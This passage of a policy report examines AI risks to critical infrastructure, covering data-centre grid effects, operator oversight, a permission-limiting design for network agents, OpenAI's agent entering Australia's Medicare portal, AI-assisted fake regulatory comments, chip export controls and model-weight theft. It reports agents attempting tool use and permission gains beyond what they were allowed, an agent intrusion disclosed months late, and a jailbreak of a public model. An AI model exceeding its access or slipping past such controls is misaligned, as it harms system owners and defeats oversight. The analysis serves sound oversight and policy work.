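The technical remedy is fairly clear, but it would benefit the grid while leaving data centres with more of the risk. A data centre loses almost nothing by switching to batteries too readily, even though the unnecessary switch harms the grid. If it waits too long, it may lose its customers' work. POWER Magazine's commentator thinks the industry should accept stricter settings anyway, though he admits that some existing equipment cannot meet them and some changes would take years. He also wants utilities to publish how their lines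 reconnect, since operators cannot adjust a data centre's counter to a sequence they have never seen.

None of these grid events was an attack or an AI malfunction. The reviews do not establish how many of the computers were running AI, and data centres also store files, host websites and process payments. In its alert, NERC asks planners to start collecting that information. AI contributes to the problem by increasing the number and size of data centres. Its electricity demand also varies in ways that older industrial demand did not, and NERC has recorded large swings within seconds.

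### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

In August 2026 ARI proposed that the president add AI to the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors. The new sector would include the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI services.

Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency to coordinate security standards and share warnings. The government would identify the providers whose failure would do the most harm. ARI says AI companies would have to report serious cyber incidents, and it also asks Congress to fund security research and direct CISA to audit AI data centres.

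CISA has four tests for a new sector. The sector's members must provide a common function, disrupting it must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination must bring a real benefit. ARI thinks AI passes all four, largely because many agencies and businesses use it and only a few companies make the underlying models.

The evidence on disruption is the weakest. A survey that ARI cites found that 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but frequent use does not necessarily mean dependence. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft letters can write them without it, but a hospital that can no longer schedule staff by hand has a serious problem if its AI system fails. To measure dependence, the government would need to find out which services stop when the AI is switched off.

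ARI's two examples of adversaries targeting or using AI infrastructure also support different conclusions. Iran's attack on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 shows that an enemy may regard such sites as worthwhile targets. The other example, a Chinese university that used AWS to gain access to advanced chips, concerns who may use computing power rather than service failures.

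In 2024 the White House turned down similar requests to create sectors for space systems, partly because space was already part of many other sectors, and for the bioeconomy, because its risks were not distinctive enough. ARI answers that space already had regulators, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that poisoned training data and stolen model weights are distinctive risks. This answers the bioeconomy objection well but is less convincing on space, because ARI's own evidence that AI is spreading through finance, energy and defence is the kind of reason officials gave for refusing a space sector.

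Kolasky's account in HSToday suggests an alternative, though he does not present it as an argument against designation. He describes AI's operations as a combination of existing sectors: information technology, manufacturing, energy, telecommunications and water. On that view, the government could add AI to the work of the agencies already responsible for those sectors, and classify firms such as chip designers and data-centre landlords as systemically important. This would avoid a dispute over which agency is responsible for a data centre, but it might leave nobody responsible for a foundation model that all the sectors use.

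Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself produce better risk assessments. The existing sectors all have lead agencies, yet GAO found that none of their AI risk assessments had evaluated the level of risk, and work on sector assessments later stopped for a policy review. A new AI sector would join the same unfinished process. The data-centre problem led to draft mandatory standards without any such designation, because FERC already had the legal power to order them and NERC had measurements of what had gone wrong.

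A lead agency could be most useful in collecting similar measurements for AI: which utilities rely on which models, how long each utility could operate without them, and how often the providers fail. Congress could require the largest providers and their infrastructure customers to report this whether or not the president designates a new sector. Designation would add a permanent office to receive the reports and act on them, which is a reasonable argument for it if the office has enough staff and legal power. Utilities that depend on the same model would still have to reduce that dependence themselves, by buying from truly independent suppliers or by staying able to run their pumps without any of them.

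## Oversight and human decisions: audits, experiments and case records

Being able to run the pumps by hand helps only if somebody notices that the AI is wrong and decides to take over. An operator on shift usually makes that decision. Infrastructure also depends on two slower processes, in which organisations report incidents so that authorities can warn others, and public bodies write the rules that plants must follow. AI can weaken all three. An operator may approve bad advice, an AI company may take months to tell anyone what its agent did, and a regulator may mistake a software-driven campaign for public opinion.

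### Why an operator may accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves and to stop looking for evidence against it. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, such as to open a valve that should stay shut, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, led by CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, warns of both mistakes.

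Buying a more accurate AI solves less of the problem than we might expect, because people check a reliable machine less carefully. The number of mistakes that reach the plant is

mistakes that get through = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the operator accepts

| Invented example, 1,000 recommendations a year | Wrong | Operator accepts | Mistakes that get through |
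|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 20 | 40% of them | 8 |
| Better AI | 5 | 90% of them | 4.5 |
| Better AI after an attacker corrupts its data | 20 | 90% of them | 18 |

The better AI makes a quarter as many mistakes as the older one, but the number that get past the operator falls by less than half. If an attacker then makes the better AI as inaccurate as the older one, more than twice as many mistakes get past the operator as with the older AI, because the operator has stopped checking.

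Too many false alarms have the opposite effect. The guidance tells operators to compare an AI's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector checks the pumps 10,000 times a year and there are ten real faults. It catches nine of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, or about 100 times. Only nine of the roughly 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. Operators who see that most alarms are false may start ignoring them all, and would then miss the real faults too.

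A utility can measure how often its own operators accept wrong recommendations by putting a few into a training exercise. The exercise also needs correct recommendations, because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### What the joint guidance recommends

The guidance treats an AI that gives advice differently from one that controls equipment. Advice can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes, so that an AI's proposal to replace a bearing gets the same review as an engineer's. The agencies warn that when an AI controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend building in points where a person must intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or another sensor disagrees with the AI.

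Operators also need a way to tell when the AI is wrong. The guidance suggests training them to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses. For example, an operator can touch a pump casing to feel whether it is hot, whatever the fault detector reports.

If the AI's performance falls below a set level, the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to plan how they will bypass or replace the AI, and to log its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the plant.

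Software that explains an AI's reasoning might help operators judge its advice, but the agencies are unsure whether these tools are good enough for OT. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer could even make automation bias worse.

All of this advice is voluntary, and the guidance gives no figures for how much any measure reduces mistakes. Following it would also take a lot of work, including an inventory of AI components, continuous logging, simulated attacks and regular reviews with suppliers. About half of respondents to the water association's 2026 survey did not even have an AI policy. An inventory would also miss a public chatbot that an employee uses without permission, so a utility has to ask its staff what they use as well as check what it has bought.

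### When there are only minutes to decide

Whether a person can usefully approve an action depends on how fast the process moves:

time left to decide = time until harm − time to notice − time to act

Suppose a tank is 60% full, its level is falling by ten percentage points an hour, and trouble starts at 20%, so the operator has four hours. If it takes half an hour to notice the fall and 15 minutes to start a pump, more than three hours remain for checking the AI's advice. But if a pump will overheat in five minutes and the operator looks at that screen every ten, there may be no time to check the advice.

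Some events happen too fast for anyone to approve a response. In the Virginia disturbance of July 2024, most of the lost demand left the grid within 16 seconds of the first voltage dip. People were still needed afterwards to restore normal conditions.

For fast processes, people have to decide in advance by setting limits that the equipment enforces. They can also limit how quickly the AI changes settings. If a controller lets the AI change a pump's speed by no more than two percentage points every ten minutes, a bad plan would take about 50 minutes to change it by ten points, which gives an operator time to notice. The limit slows sound plans equally, so the operator must be able to override it when firefighters suddenly need more water.

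### Agents that can read but not write

A stricter approach is to stop an AI agent from changing important equipment directly. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, describes such a design. The design controls more than 20 agents that help run a large cloud provider's network.

An agent may give different responses to the same input, and text it reads can mislead it, so engineers cannot test it as thoroughly as an ordinary program. In this design, an agent can read from network devices and the core platform but cannot write to either. When it finds a fault, it requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested in advance. The playbook makes the change. Agents can write to some less critical systems, such as those that collect measurements.

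Each agent works on behalf of a person, and its access is limited to

what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the situation allows

where ∩ means that only items on all the lists count. At a water utility, an engineer might have permission to view pumps 1 to 10, the agent pumps 1 to 5, and the current incident might concern pumps 4 to 7. The agent could then view only pumps 4 and 5.

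The software checks every request against five sets of rules, which cover the platform, the tool, the function, the values entered and the circumstances. A rule might allow a function only during an incident and on no more than ten devices. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in eight months. The system detected and blocked 47 attempts to gain extra permissions, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate requests. The agents regularly tried to use tools they had no permission to use, partly because they hallucinated abilities. This is a good reason to refuse anything the rules do not explicitly allow.

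The results are promising but come from the team that built the system, and the paper is inconsistent about how much work the system handled. Its summary gives thousands of operations a day, while its results give 450. Forty-seven blocked attempts are also too few to show that the barrier is nearly perfect. If each attempt had a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that all 47 failed would still be about 5% (0.94⁴⁷). The count also excludes attempts that the system did not detect.

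An authorised change can also be wrong. For example, an agent that receives false readings of an overflowing tank might request the approved routine that stops the pump. The system would record no violation, even if the town ran short of water. A utility could reduce this risk by having the routine check a separate gauge before stopping the pump.

The design has another weakness that matters for small utilities. The person the agent works for must be logged in, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge can be a problem outside working hours. Each team that owns a tool must also know enough about security to write its own access rules correctly. A town with two operators and a part-time IT contractor would probably need a supplier to write the rules and routines, and would then depend on that supplier.

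### The 83-day delay in the Medicare case

Limits on agents protect the organisation that sets them, but not others whose systems another company's agent enters, so they need to hear about it quickly. After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the Australian government heard nothing for almost twelve weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

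| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 4 days |
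| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. If a rule had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send its notification by 15 August instead of 10 September. Even then, the notification could have come up to 57 days after the intrusion, because for most of that time OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

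Faster detection would shorten the longer part of the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. One case is encouraging, but not enough to show that the monitoring will catch most hacks.

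The delay would have mattered even if the agent had done nothing harmful. It had found a way to make the server follow instructions without an account or password, and that weakness, which criminals could also have found, was still there when staff checked in September.

The last nine days of the delay occurred on the government's side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email arrived early on a Thursday. Staff found it on Friday afternoon and began checking the weakness on Monday. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

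Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, which many small water utilities could not afford. If an AI company discovered that its agent had entered such a utility's systems, it might not know whom to contact, and an email to the billing office could go unread for much longer than 36 hours. A phone call to a national duty officer who can reach the utility's operators would be more reliable.

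### Who must report an AI incident?

Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Its critical infrastructure law also requires operators to report incidents, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Comparative Guide* explains. These duties generally fall on the organisation that suffers the intrusion, so they do little when only the AI company knows about it, as in the Medicare case.

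In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify authorities and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. On 10 November, the government announced that it would create such a duty. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", and a new regulator could penalise them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

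The wider duty is useful because an agent can behave dangerously without breaking into a system. If it spends an hour guessing passwords at a waterworks and fails, there may be no intrusion to report, but the waterworks' operators would still want to know about the attempt.

A parliamentary committee has since recommended clear deadlines for these reports. It also recommended limiting how regulators can use information that companies give to certain authorities, so that companies don't have to supply evidence that is then used to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties. None of these recommendations has changed the law, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

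The United States has been working on its own reporting rule since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act directs CISA to make infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and two later targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

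Under the proposal, an incident counts if it puts information or computer systems at risk "without lawful authority" and its effects are substantial. The examples below apply that wording to AI, but they are only a guide because the final text is not public and the proposal was not written with these cases in mind.

| Case at a US utility | Would the utility have to report it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder corrupts a forecasting model and the pumps stop | Probably, once the utility has good reason to believe it happened |
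| Staff find the corrupted model before it does any harm | Doubtful, because the effects may not be substantial |
| A supplier's model learned a backdoor from text on the public web | Unclear, because nobody may have broken into a computer |
| Another company's AI agent enters the control network | Probably, if the effects are substantial |
| An AI makes a mistake by itself and floods a pumping station | Apparently not, because nobody acted without authority |

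The AI company in the fourth case would apparently have no duty under this rule, because the incident happened to the utility. American law therefore has much the same gap that the Medicare case exposed in Australia. The Straits Times reports that a bill in Congress would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, but that no American system generally requires this yet.

The last case matters because design failures are one of CISA's three categories of AI risk. Other safety rules may require a report of the flood, but CISA would not necessarily learn that an AI had caused it. A near miss that nobody has to report, such as a backdoor found in testing, could also be the best warning for other users of the same model.

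CISA estimates that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply with the proposed CIRCIA rule on reporting cyber incidents, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Critics say the proposal is too broad, is unclear about what counts as an incident, and duplicates dozens of existing rules. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said he was glad of the delay because he wanted a single reporting rule rather than an additional one, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). Other members of Congress are pressing CISA to finish the rule.

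Small organisations can fairly object to the burden, because their staff may have to write the report while still repairing the damage. The proposal exempts many small businesses, though not those in certain categories, such as hospitals. But exemptions also reduce what the government can learn. GAO found that almost all of the sector agencies' AI risk assessments lacked estimates of likelihood, which the agencies could make using the reports. If small utilities do not report, they will be among the organisations the agencies know least about. A short first report by phone, with the details due later, would be a reasonable compromise.

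### Software-driven comments on energy and air rules

CISA has invited public comments on the CIRCIA rule, as American agencies usually do before adopting a rule. Comments can expose practical problems that officials have missed. They also give officials an impression of how many people object, but software can now easily distort that impression.

The best-documented case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric ones. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*, the rules would have required manufacturers to meet rising targets for zero-emission models and pay a fee of $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent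 about 2,490 early deaths over 26 years.

Southern California's air board received more than 30,000 written comments on proposed rules to phase out gas furnaces, according to Food Manufacturing's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces*. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) established from public records that more than 20,000 of them opposed the rules and came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

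It is less clear how much of the text an AI wrote. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than 500,000 residents and sent messages only for those who agreed, according to ZDNet Korea. If so, the software helped real people express a view, as form letters have done for decades.

The district's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied: two confirmed that they had sent the message, and three said they knew nothing about it. These replies are good evidence that some comments used people's names without their consent, but they give little indication of how many. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of false names could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

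It is also uncertain whether the comments changed the result. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so two different votes would have reversed the decision. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on an item. But the district itself declined to comment on their effect, and the board had other reasons to vote no:

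- The top federal prosecutor in the area had threatened to sue if the board adopted the rules.
- One member who voted no said the rules would penalise people by making appliances more expensive, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).
- Some members doubted that the electricity grid could cope with the extra demand, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.
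- The gas utility, property interests and local officials spoke against the rules in person, as Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) describes.

The emails may have changed the outcome of a close vote, or given members a way to justify a decision they had already made. The published evidence is not enough to tell which.

Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion article that calls for criminal investigations, describes a campaign there against air rules. Ten residents denied sending emails that carried their names. A group had submitted the messages through a platform that advertises its use of AI. Chevron gave the accused group $150,000, and after the campaign, regulators recommended delaying the rules, according to *Chevron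 Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). This timing does not prove that the campaign caused the delay.

The opinion article also reports that CiviClick gathered support for a gas pipeline expansion in North Carolina, and that some people whom officials contacted there did not know about the messages sent in their names. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio officials have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, but its summary does not attribute them to AI.

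These cases are about energy and air pollution rather than plant safety. But the same method could work against a proposed rule requiring utilities to replace old controllers or report incidents, especially if the rule is before a small board that rarely hears from the public. The harm would be slow and hard to trace, since nobody could identify the attack that a rejected rule would have prevented.

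A ban on machine-written comments would be hard to enforce and would affect people who use AI to express a genuine opinion. Checking names is more practical. If an agency contacts a random sample of senders and 60 of 100 replies are denials, the share of false names among people like those who replied is between about 50% and 70%. The South Coast district received only five replies. Checking 100 before the vote might have taken its staff a few days and would have given the board a much better idea of how much weight to give the other 20,000 comments.

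## How these threats compare with chip export and hardware controls

Secured meters, fixed limits, strong passwords and prompt incident reports work at or near the place where something could go wrong, while chip controls work much further from it. A government that restricts chips hopes to leave a hostile state with less computing power, so that any AI the state uses against a power grid will be weaker, arrive later or run in fewer copies.

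### From fewer chips to fewer attacks

A country that cannot buy advanced chips has less compute to spend:

compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × time

A developer with less compute can do less training. By a common approximation, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. The Chinchilla research found that developers with more compute should increase the weights and the training text in about equal proportion. A developer with a quarter of a competitor's compute should therefore train a model with about half as many weights on about half as much text.

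The smaller model will usually be less capable, but better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose they halve it every eight months (the numbers here are invented). A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute needs two halvings, so it reaches the same ability 16 months later. If the rival also doubles its own compute every year, the delay falls to under ten months.

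A trained model also needs chips to run. If one copy takes eight chips, a rival with 60,000 chips can run 7,500 copies at once, and a rival with 30,000 can run 3,750. A partial shortage should reduce the number of attacks more than their quality. AISI found that performance on its practice networks rose with the logarithm of the compute an agent used, so halving an agent's compute lowers its performance by only about 30% of what a tenfold increase would add (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3).

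### The rules in December 2026

American policy on these chips loosened in January 2026 and tightened in November. Congress may tighten it further.

| Measure | What it does | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule on H200-class chips | Lets the Commerce Department consider sales to China case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Requires a licence to supply data centres that rent a lot of compute to companies from China and other restricted countries | In force since 19 November |
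| Chip Security Act | Would require checks on where exported chips are | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would block sales of more advanced chips to China | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |

The January rule covers Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Commerce's default had been to refuse such sales. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set the new conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait for their chips, and that shipments to China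 will be no more than half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely.

The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same family in the quarter ending 25 October, but said in November that it was no longer shipping them.

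Nvidia did not explain why it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. China's import restrictions limited those chips more tightly than US export controls did.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the AI Overwatch Act would block the next generation of chips, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe the ban as permanent. By Eastland's account, the act would apparently leave H200 sales to the Commerce Department's discretion.

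### Renting chips abroad

The November rule addresses Chinese developers who get around the older rules by renting restricted chips in another country instead of importing them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide companies from restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This score rises with a chip's operations per second and the precision of the numbers it handles. If a data centre operator will not name its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew.

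With some exceptions, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days (until about 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold President Biden's revoked executive order set for the most closely watched models. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model on rented chips.

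The rule is a much weaker obstacle to an attack than to training a model. As an illustration, if each copy of a model used eight chips and served eight agents at once, 750 chips could run 750 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those chips could be spread across several sites, because separate agents do not need to exchange data constantly the way chips training one model do. The rule adds up the compute of linked data centres, but it appears to let a customer rent smaller amounts at several unlinked sites.

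### Checking where a chip is

Hardware controls could make smuggling harder by revealing when a chip has left its approved location. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

To check a chip's location using signals, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A reply within ten milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, because the signal had to travel both ways. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was not in mainland China, but not to identify which neighbouring country it was in. A slow reply would prove little, since the network might be busy. The method also depends on a secret key that a smuggler cannot copy from the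 chip to another machine.

The industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him. Eastland reports that the company will require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors for government audits.

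Much will depend on the method Commerce chooses. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which might give a smuggler time to prepare, and allows Commerce up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection to predictable inspections is sound.

Even perfect tracking would only establish where a chip is, and a chip in Malaysia may still work for a customer in China.

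### Do the controls work?

There is good evidence that buyers try to evade chip export controls, but much weaker evidence about what the controls achieve. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and with six other companies in Southeast Asia. These cases show that the gaps in the controls are large enough to matter, but not what share of China's chips came through them.

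Approved sales are a separate problem. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation that found that some approved buyers were tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Critics of the controls point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Some Chinese developers also trained leading models on chips that were still legal to export, which could mean that compute matters less than officials thought or that officials set the limits too high.

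Beijing's restrictions on the H200 make the effect of American controls even harder to measure. If Chinese developers fall behind for lack of chips, researchers will have to separate the effect of those controls from that of China's policy of favouring domestic chips, which the controls may have encouraged.

### When Commerce controlled the models themselves

In June 2026 the US government briefly extended export controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models at the time. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first use of American export controls on an AI model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

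The reason was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, a partner company had found one that it said gave Fable, the version meant for the public, the abilities of the more restricted Mythos. Anthropic said the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

Commerce later let selected organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but this was not an export order.

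An older control, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. Neither control is in force as of December 2026, although Commerce could presumably issue another order like the one in June.

The June order had the same effect as a failure at a shared supplier. Anthropic did not begin restoring access until 1 July, so any utility that relied on Fable would have lost it for almost three weeks, at the same time as every other customer. A control meant to keep a dangerous ability from attackers could therefore interrupt the services it was supposed to protect.

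### Why stolen weights connect the two agendas

Chip controls slow a rival mainly by making training harder, but a rival who steals a finished model's weights can skip the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, examines how developers could prevent such theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that hold the weights, including break-ins, bribed employees and physical access. It also describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that is meant to withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

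A thief could copy a model's weights quickly over a fast connection, which helps explain why RAND wants developers to keep them on a few closely monitored systems. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them at one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the only route out of the building carried ten megabits per second, it would take about nine days, and the developer would have far longer to notice. But Dubber and Lazar's examples of large data thefts that nobody detected in time suggest that developers should not rely on detection alone.

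Protecting model weights and restricting chips reinforce each other. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, so a state with few chips can run few copies even if it has the weights. Without stolen weights, a state with many chips still has to train its own model.

The restricted access and detailed logs that make model weights harder to steal also make them harder to alter secretly. This matters to a utility that buys a model, even if the utility has no interest in competition with China. But these measures don't protect against a backdoor that a model learned in training, and preventing theft is irrelevant for open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

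### How much time do the controls buy?

Open-weight models matter here because attackers can run them without being monitored or banned by an AI company. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. On cyber tasks, AISI put two Chinese models four to seven months behind.

These figures do not measure the effect of chip controls. They measure the gap with the controls in place, and the effect is the difference between that gap and the one that would exist without them:

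time bought = actual lag − lag without controls

A four-month lag means the controls delayed Chinese models by three months if those models would otherwise have been one month behind, and by six if they would have been two months ahead. A state may also keep its best models private, in which case its attackers would be less far behind than its public models are.

A delay is useful only if defenders use the time to improve their defenses. In the earlier invented example, attackers with AI succeeded 60 times a year when 4% of plants were exposed. Suppose operators are steadily reducing that share to 0.5% over two years.

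| When attackers get the better tools | Share of plants still exposed | Successful attacks per year, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 4% | 60 |
| After four months | 3.4% | 51 |
| After seven months | 3.0% | 45 |
| After two years | 0.5% | 7 or 8 |

If operators make no repairs, the number is 60 no matter when the tools arrive. Four months may be only one maintenance season for a water utility, so it would have to plan its repairs before the better model appeared.

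However, the delay recurs with every new model. Anthropic first limited Mythos to partners so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. A cloud company that can update its systems overnight could fix many flaws in four months. A utility would benefit indirectly from its suppliers' safer products, if it can install the updates.

### Four views of what to protect first

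The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives compute the highest priority. The best argument for this is that chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a government can count them and stop some of them at a border. Data and methods are much easier to copy. Chip controls also work before an attack begins and do not require action from thousands of small utilities.

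In September 2025 the Atlantic Council, another think tank, argued that policymakers had neglected the data components of AI. Training data, test data and model weights pass through many organisations, and each transfer is a chance to steal or corrupt them. The poisoning experiments support this concern, because planting bad documents did not require a better chip than the developer had. Data is difficult to regulate because it doesn't come from a small group of manufacturers, so a data policy has to reach developers, suppliers and operators one by one.

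Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI system is. They point to Ukrainian forces, which use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices with about a fourteenth of an H200 chip's power. They would define weaponisation by what a person intends to do with a system, or by what the system can immediately do, including disabling critical infrastructure. Live tests of dangerous abilities would then replace a single compute threshold.

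The Ukrainian example is convincing for military targeting, where a small model can learn one narrow task, but less so for attacks on industrial controls. In PLCBench, the best model succeeded far more often than the rest, which suggests that general ability still matters a lot. More training compute is one way to get that ability, though the benchmark does not show how much compute each model used.

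Gupta and Reddie also argue that a threshold becomes open to bargaining when it isn't tied to a clearly defined danger. Recent history fits this argument. Commerce relaxed its policy on the H200 after months of lobbying by Nvidia, and Congress moved towards stricter laws after a scandal about the company's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy. Neither the lobbying nor the scandal changed what an H200 can do. A test of dangerous abilities would give officials a firmer basis for a decision, but scores can also mislead, since added tools had a large effect in CritBench.

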